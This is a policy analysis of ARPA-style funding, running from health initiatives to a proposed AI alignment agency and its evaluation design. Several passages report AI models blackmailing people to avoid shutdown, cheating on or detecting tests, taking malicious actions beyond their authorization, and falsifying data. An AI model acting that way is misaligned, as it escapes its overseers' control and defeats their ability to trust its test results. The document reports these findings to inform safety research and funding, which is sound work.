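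The evidence that local benefits protect a program is weak. ARPA-H chose Dallas for one of its three offices in 2023, but the House's next proposal still gave the agency only $500 million. The HIV plan fits this explanation even less well. It gave priority to seven states with many rural infections, including Oklahoma and Alabama. Tom Cole of Oklahoma chairs the House Appropriations Committee and Robert Aderholt of Alabama leads its health subcommittee, but their committee still proposed ending much of the plan. Local benefits may have more influence on senators, who represent whole states, or in the private negotiations over a final bill.

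A health initiative's ties to one politician do not consistently predict whether it will survive. The second Moonshot, which Biden ran from his White House, suggests that distance is safer. But the Senate named the first Moonshot's funding provision after Biden's son Beau, who died of brain cancer in 2015, and Congress paid that money in full under Trump. The HIV plan was Trump's own, yet members of his party tried to end it while he was president. ARPA-H is harder to classify because Biden created it, but Bob Wright had promoted the idea to Trump's White House years earlier, so it was never only a Democratic project.

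Six cases are too few to distinguish among five explanations. The cases also aren't independent, since three received money from the same law and all six depended on the same two appropriations committees. ARPA-H and the second Moonshot have each been through only one change of president. All six are famous, and selecting famous initiatives leaves out those that ended before many people had heard of them.

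A better study would start with every health research initiative that presidents announced over several decades, then record what had happened to each one's name, funding, staff and aims two years after each change of president. It would need to count money committed as well as money appropriated.

BRAIN has supporters in both parties but no more scheduled money, so its 2027 appropriation will help show whether that support is enough to keep it funded. ARPA-H faces a similar test when its authorization ends in September 2028, just before the next presidential election, though Congress could keep funding the agency without renewing the authorization.

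## Public funders of alignment research that use program managers

The closest counterpart to ARPA-H in alignment research is Safeguarded AI, a single program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where program directors do much the same job as ARPA-H's program managers. No government has an alignment agency on the scale of ARPA-H. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests advanced AI systems for the government, but it also runs the Alignment Project, in which reviewers choose among researchers' own proposals.

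### A proof before an AI system acts

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. The program has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. The gatekeeper would let the system act only if the system supplied a mathematical proof that its actions were safe enough.

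Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they don't know about it. They then specify what counts as safe, such as a limit on how much the AI system may raise the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI system must then produce a certificate that shows mathematically that its way of running the grid meets the specification.

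One type of certificate, a Lyapunov function, gives every state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the AI system's actions always lower this number, the grid must settle into a stable state, just as the ball settles at the bottom. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann explains that AI can therefore search for the function while people rely on a small, trusted checker.

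If engineers leave a danger out of the model or the specification behind a proof, the AI system can pass every check and still do harm. This is a serious limit for alignment, where much of the difficulty is in stating what people want. ARIA recognized the problem and invited economists, lawyers and social scientists to study whose preferences a specification should reflect.

The program originally had four main parts. The table draws on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and two funding notices from Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI* and *ARIA*.

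| Part | Purpose | Initial funding or awards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | 22 projects |
| Software | A platform for writing and checking proofs | £14.2 million | Continues with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | AI systems trained to use the platform | £18 million | Canceled in November 2025 |
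| Applications | Trials in areas such as energy and medicine | Nine teams in 2025 | Second phase dropped in favor of cybersecurity |

### Why ARIA canceled the £18 million phase

ARIA had planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to one nonprofit organization. ARIA first offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of them.

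In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA redirected £18 million to theory and software. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities the program needed without ARIA's help. ARIA's chief technology officer asked about the original plan, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

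The reasoning behind the decision was sound. ARPA-H asks its managers why nobody else will do the work they propose, and by late 2025 Dalrymple no longer had a good answer to that question. ARIA also published the reason for the decision and where the money went, whereas ARPA-H's latest budget request gives no example of a project the agency stopped.

But ARIA canceled this phase before choosing a winner, so the case doesn't show whether its directors can recognize a failing team and end its funding. The cancellation also came near the deadline, after teams had spent months preparing, and researchers may be less willing to prepare for the next competition.

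### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

In 2026 ARIA changed the applications work too. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI for specific tasks through a gatekeeper, instead of through a general chatbot. That plan assumed developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had proved this assumption wrong. Ammann also judged that countries were now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

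Ammann had helped run the program since before it began, and she became its director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. The handover was easier than many ARPA programs are likely to have, because she already knew the work and the teams.

The goal of the applications part is now to prove that important software has no flaws an attacker could exploit. DARPA showed this was possible in its HACMS program, whose verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

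The labor required has been the obstacle to formally verifying software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, says verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites a 2025 test in which AI models had to write programs and prove that they met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language but only 27 percent in another. It was still unclear whether AI could do this for software that people depend on.

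The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, and then an independent team attacks it for one week. The original teams spend the last week studying the results and agreeing on a new target with ARIA. One suggested target is the software that decides which devices may join a private network. A team would have to prove that the software never gives an unauthorized device access.

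The attackers are a valuable addition because they can find dangers that the specification missed. ARIA has also made its targets adjustable, which makes sense when AI is improving quickly. But if teams choose new targets every eight weeks, ARIA will need to keep a clear record of the old ones, or nobody will be able to tell whether a team has made its targets more ambitious or quietly lowered them.

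ARIA offered £20 million for this work and has since backed eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first were due to start in September 2026, and all should end by November 2027.

Safeguarded AI has so far produced mainly mathematical foundations, early software and studies of possible uses. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and modeled how those chains operate. The program has not yet shown a critical system running in everyday use with the guarantees Dalrymple had in mind.

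The program has also moved away from alignment. Secure software could help people contain a dangerous AI system, but it doesn't give the system the right goals. The program's success depends partly on whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes much more capable, which Ammann lists as an open question.

Dalrymple sees one way the tools could still help with alignment. AI systems in training often find tricks that earn a reward without doing the task. A program can pass a set of tests with such a trick, but a proof is harder to fake because it has to cover every case. AI companies could therefore use ARIA's free tools to train more reliable systems, though this training would probably also make them more capable.

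### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, several charities, and ARIA.

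The two broad goals in AISI's *Our priority research areas* were to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Researchers proposed their own projects within those goals. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

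Sixty projects in eight countries, about 7 percent of applications, won funding. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. The projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Economists at Yale and MIT, for instance, are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system affect its behavior. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

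Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build an AI system that is safe by design. Bengio is also one of the project's expert advisers, according to AISI, and the advisers guide its research focus. Members of the Blue Ribbon Panel had the same kind of conflict of interest, though the overlap is not evidence that Bengio influenced the award.

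AI companies also have an interest in the research they are helping to fund. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total, and Zico Kolter, a member of its board, is another adviser. Having a public body at the center offers some protection, provided it would fund a project whose results might embarrass a donor.

In February 2026 AISI promised a second round of the project that summer, but it later announced in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. In October the government gave the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, so AISI could probably afford another round if it made one a priority.

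AISI's smaller Challenge Fund follows the ARPA model more closely. AISI's *Grants* describes awards of up to £200,000 and says that a member of staff helps each shortlisted applicant develop the proposal. AISI then normally pays each month for work already done, and only if the team reports on its milestones.

### American programs on reliable AI

The United States has funded work on reliable AI for years, usually on narrower problems than alignment. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, began the TrojAI program in 2019 to detect hidden triggers that attackers plant in AI models. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a more traditional $20 million competition for research grants, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

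DARPA and NSF now have a joint program, AI Forge, and work on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. NSF says the program aims to make AI more reliable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators, and secure against adversaries. These aims overlap with alignment, but the program's purpose is national security, and a commander may be able to predict and control a weapon whose effects most people would not want.

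The agencies first published a list of critical problems and asked universities what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge* explains that a forum of universities, companies and government officials will then fund and manage university-led projects. This arrangement spreads the authority that DARPA normally gives to one program manager. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post that shared the launch letter with AI safety researchers, welcomed the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military use.

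### Proposals for something larger

Several writers want a much bigger public effort, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), by a sociologist and statistician, called for an international project more ambitious than the original. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal urged President Trump to start an American one, so that AI would reliably serve the country's interests and values.

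The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government spend several billion dollars training AI models larger than any company could justify commercially, to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. Early warning would be useful, but the government would have to build the dangerous systems first. The plan also dates from when training a leading model cost at most about $200 million. Companies' spending has since grown so much that several billion dollars would buy a much smaller lead.

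The most modest proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, has the clearest budget. It would expand CAISI into a center with its own secure computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The center would test AI systems for catastrophic risks, advise the president in an emergency and promote research on reliability. It would be closer to AISI than to ARPA-H, since funding outside researchers would be at most part of its work.

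### Who chooses, and how much they spend

The existing programs differ in who defines the problem, who proposes the work and who picks the winners.

| Program | Who defines the problem? | Who proposes the work? | Who picks the winners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Program director | Research teams, subject to ARIA's approval of targets | Program director, with advice from experts |
| Challenge Fund | AISI, in broad terms | Researchers, with help from AISI staff | AISI |
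| Alignment Project | AISI, in broad terms | Researchers | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| AI Forge | DARPA, NSF and CAISI | Universities | A forum of universities, companies and officials |

Only Safeguarded AI clearly follows the ARPA model. Its director must explain the choices to colleagues at ARIA before they become final, but doesn't have to follow reviewers' scores. Under the Manhattan Project proposals, the government would direct the work itself, which would leave researchers even less room for their own ideas.

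All the British sums are small compared with ARPA-H's $1.5 billion a year. Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about $79 million, or $23 million a year, at the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. ARPA-H receives about 65 times as much each year. But ARPA-H runs more than two dozen programs, and a typical one costs $50 million to $150 million. Safeguarded AI is therefore a normal size for an ARPA program, though Britain has only one such program and an alignment agency would have many.

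Charities also spend little on alignment research compared with ARPA-H. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment projects in 2024, equal to about three days of ARPA-H's budget.

A comparison with AI companies is harder because they seldom publish what they spend on safety. One of the few published figures is OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, but that money funds other people's research and excludes what OpenAI spends on its own. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because work that makes a chatbot follow instructions is both alignment research and product development.

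The Alignment Project gives a better idea of what more public money could buy. Forty-one of its shortlisted proposals did not win funding. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million, the same amount that ARIA set aside for machine learning and then decided it did not need to spend there.

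## Which lessons carry over to an alignment agency

The argument for an alignment agency modeled on ARPA-H has six premises. Azoulay and colleagues described the general conditions under which ARPA agencies work, and AI researchers have published views on whether alignment is ready for a concerted push. Most of the points about hiring, speed and politics are inferences from ARPA-H's record.

| Premise | What the health record suggests | Basis for applying it to alignment |
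|---|---|---|
| The science is ready | Money achieves little when nobody understands the problem | Published, but researchers disagree |
| Managers can measure progress | A vague goal can't show success or failure | Published |
| The agency can hire good managers | ARPA-H has about half as many as it wanted | Inference |
| Somebody will use the results | An invention can fail for lack of a buyer | Published claims about companies' motives, otherwise inference |
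| Results will arrive in time | Programs start slowly and last for years | Inference |
| The agency can survive unwelcome findings | Presidents can dismiss directors | Inference |

All six would matter little if more effort didn't make AI safer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks it would. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7 percent. His estimate combines coordination and investment, so it doesn't show what research money alone would achieve.

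### Is alignment ready for a large program?

Some researchers think alignment is further along than cancer biology was in 1971. Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His best evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the result. Scores improved greatly over six months of 2025. A modest amount of new training data also nearly eliminated one group of failures, including blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

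AI systems can now do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems develop methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The AI systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each person had at most eight hours, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or AI systems would do better over a year.

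Program managers would have plenty of projects to fund. Open Philanthropy has published a guide to 21 research directions with about 100 example projects. But NCI learned from its seven-volume cancer plan in the 1970s that having a long list does not mean people agree on a goal.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "alignment". Researchers may call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what its developers want, if it doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, or if it doesn't pursue aims that would lead it to take control from people. Progress on one can set back another. For instance, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but if the model has bad aims, the added competence may make it better at deceiving its overseers.

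Others doubt that a solution exists. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values are too unstable to define the goal, and that harm can arise from the way many AI systems and people interact even if each system is aligned. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has also said success may be impossible. These are good reasons not to promise a complete solution, but an agency could still be worthwhile if it reduced the danger, just as cancer research is worthwhile without a universal cure.

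Much of the disagreement is about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Leike agrees that nobody knows how to align systems whose work people can't understand. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to grade and made little progress. In an August 2026 debate, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current institutions could not align superintelligent AI. Geoffrey Irving, a former AISI researcher, strongly disagreed, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

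Alignment is therefore partly ready. Work on known, measurable failures resembles a young technology that is improving quickly, while supervising AI systems much more capable than people is closer to trying to cure cancer in 1971.

ARPA-style program managers are best suited to measurable failures, which companies are already reducing. They are less suited to harder alignment research, because nobody can yet write good milestones for it. An alignment agency would probably need long-term grants for that research as well as ARPA-style programs.

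An alignment agency should also avoid deadlines for a solution. In 2023 Leike, then at OpenAI, helped lead a team that aimed to align superintelligent AI within four years, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). That put the deadline in mid-2027. In September 2026 OpenAI said the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

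### How a model can pass a test and still be unsafe

Alignment has no equivalent of the cancer death rate. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success partly as getting a significant share of the benefits of superintelligent AI, which nobody can measure in advance. Managers would have to rely on tests of current models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how such a test can mislead. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time with OpenAI's product safeguards off, and that Astra never did.

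Britain's AISI got a different result in its own simulations. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that Astra took malicious actions up to 12 percent of the time, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software, when the instructions didn't make clear whether it could use the internet. An agency that had set a score of zero on OpenAI's test as its milestone would have paid the team in full.

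The two results are compatible, because the tests differed and AISI's rules were ambiguous. Astra also seems to be a real improvement. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But the perfect score showed only that Astra stayed within its limits in one kind of situation.

Unlike a tumor in a clinical trial, an AI model can often detect that it is being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent group that tested the AI model Astra early, concluded that this made its test results much less useful. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, which leaves testers with less to check.

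In January 2026, Leike thought test awareness had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results. By November, Anthropic had reviewed a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated whether this awareness made the model look better or worse.

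An alignment agency that relies on safety tests could reject a good method as easily as approve a bad one. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test moved its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

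Detecting rare failures requires large tests. Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in 0.17 percent of runs of one simulated task. A tester would need about 1,760 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

ARPA-H struggles to match private pay even though it can offer salaries of up to $400,000 a year. It has made little use of bonuses. GAO reported that only six of its 66 scientific staff had received a recruitment incentive by July 2024.

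An alignment agency would compete for researchers with richer employers. AI companies pay senior researchers partly in shares, and the total can be several times the federal pay limit. A researcher who turned down $1.5 million a year from a company to take $400,000 from the government would give up $3.3 million over a three-year term.

The agency would need only a few dozen managers, and some people accept lower pay for work they think is important. Irving joined AISI after working at several AI companies, but he has since left to become chief scientist of a new organization, so keeping such people may be as hard as hiring them.

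A manager who still owned shares in an AI company could profit from a favorable test result, so an alignment agency should probably make its managers sell such shares instead of only disclosing them.

The agency's teams could need fewer people if AI models work as researchers. But a reader replying to Leike's essay warned that closely related models may make the same errors of judgment, leaving no independent check. A public funder could pay teams to replicate important results with models from different companies.

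### Who would use the results?

The main users of an alignment agency's research would be the companies that build the strongest models. The Institute for Progress argues that AI may bring risks industry has little incentive to solve. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". If both are right, public money could fund work that companies neglect, but companies may also ignore the results.

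OpenAI's recent conduct is encouraging. It canceled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). A company willing to cancel a launch for that reason has a use for better tests and training methods. But the decision was voluntary, and a company under more commercial pressure might choose differently.

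A government can also influence a market in which it buys little. Azoulay and colleagues note that the military now buys only a small fraction of the world's computers, so DARPA has had to find other ways to steer the technology. An alignment agency could help other departments write safety requirements for the AI systems they buy, which would give companies a reason to adopt the agency's methods.

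The agency could do a lot of research without the companies' help. The AI researchers in Chen's study trained each test model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, 10,000 such runs would cost $20,000, excluding the AI researchers. Freely available models are also becoming realistic test subjects. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

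To check whether a method works on the strongest models, the agency would need access before release, a way to examine their internal workings, and permission to retrain copies. It would also need records of how the models behave in ordinary use, with private details removed. Hsu and Arnesen could compare models' behavior in tests with their behavior in ordinary use because they work at the company that holds those records.

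Companies will share such material only if they trust the agency to protect it. Azoulay and colleagues warn that an ARPA agency can lose its reputation by mishandling confidential ideas. A leaked AI model would do far more damage than a leaked proposal, so the agency would probably have to do its most sensitive work on the companies' own computers.

### Slow programs in a fast field

ARPA-H chose the teams for its surgical imaging program 29 months after Congress first funded the agency. At that pace, an alignment agency that Congress funded in March 2027 would choose its first teams in August 2029, and a three-year program would end in 2032.

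AI companies move much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Findings about their models can go out of date within days. In early November, the researcher peralice reported that telling models they were being tested hardly changed how often they cheated. Four days later, a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, behaved differently (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

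ARPA-H is slow partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. Many alignment experiments take hours or days, so most of the delay at an alignment agency would come from hiring, choosing teams and signing agreements, which the agency can speed up.

ARPA-H takes two to three months to interview candidates for program manager. An alignment agency could start by borrowing managers from AISI, DARPA or universities, and approve a group of research teams in advance. It could also copy the *Alignment Journal*, which pays reviewers and gives them a bonus for finishing early. Even if these steps save time, the agency should favor tests, tools and theory that would still be useful after several new generations of models.

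### Protection for unwelcome findings

The law authorizing ARPA-H protects it mainly from NIH. An alignment agency would have more powerful opponents, because it might find that a company's most profitable model was unsafe or that the government had bought a system it couldn't control.

A company's simplest response to a bad result would be to end the agency's access, so the agency should secure access by law or by a contract that continues after such a result. Its money should come from Congress rather than from the companies. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, cited in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that describing misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers avoid accountability. An agency funded by the companies would struggle to answer that charge.

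Protecting the director from a president is harder. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court has rejected such protection for the single head of a powerful agency. Rules on publication might work better. Before a test, the agency and the company could agree that the results would become public after 90 days, except for details that would help an attacker. A university could hold a copy so a new director couldn't easily suppress the findings.

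Such rules might discourage companies from cooperating. The 90 days would give them time to fix a problem before the agency publishes it, as software companies often get when a researcher finds a security flaw. An agency with no power to publish would get more cooperation, but the public would have little reason to believe its reassurances.

### A $50 million program through the Heilmeier questions

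Suppose the agency's first program has three years and $50 million to make AI agents behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. The table gives illustrative answers for this program to the ten questions that ARPA-H originally used.

| Question | Answer | How firm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What are you trying to do? | Make behavior in tests a reliable guide to behavior in use | Firm |
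| 2. How is it done today? | Companies audit their own models, and outsiders lack records of real use | Firm |
| 3. What is new? | Researchers can partly read a model's internal state, and AI can try many training methods cheaply | Fairly firm |
| 4. Who cares? | Companies and governments that must decide whether a model is safe | Firm on interest, a guess on adoption |
| 5. What are the risks? | Training may hide test awareness without changing its effects | Firm that it could happen, a guess how often |
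| 6. How long will it take? | One year on open models, then two on the strongest | Guess |
| 7. How much will it cost? | $50 million | Firm as a limit, a guess as to what is enough |
| 8. What are the exams? | Low rates of cheating, with little difference between test and normal conditions | Firm numbers, a guess whether they predict real use |
| 9. How will everyone get access? | Free publication of methods and most tests | Firm for open models only |
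| 10. How could people misuse it? | A developer could make a harmful model consistent too | Firm that it could happen, a guess how likely |

In the first year, six teams would receive $2 million each. The best three would then receive $8 million each for the next two years. Of the remaining $14 million, $6 million would pay an independent testing team, $6 million would buy computing power and $2 million would be a reserve.

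The milestone exam needs careful design. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when its instructions included a line stating that the test measured behavior. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. If the only milestone were a gap of less than five percentage points between the two conditions, Fable 5.1 would pass and Fable 5.2 would fail, although Fable 5.1 cheated more in both.

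The first-year milestone should therefore require a gap of less than five points and a cheating rate below 5 percent in each condition, without a significant loss of ability. For the final exam, the testing team would write scenarios that the other teams had never seen and require a gap of less than one point. If a model cheats about 5 percent of the time, measuring the gap to within one point takes about 3,650 runs in each condition. That is affordable for short tasks but could be expensive for tasks that last a day.

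ARPA-H also asks why nobody else will do the work within five years. The answer here is weak, because Anthropic and OpenAI are already studying test awareness and could solve the problem first. The manager should review their progress every six months and be ready to move the money, as ARIA did with its £18 million. The best reason for a public program is that its testers would have no product to sell.

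The final exam would also require comparing the models' test results with records of real use, which only the companies hold. Before announcing the program, the manager should get at least one company to agree in writing to share those records. If every company refuses, the agency should fund only the first year, on open models, and tell Congress why it stopped there.
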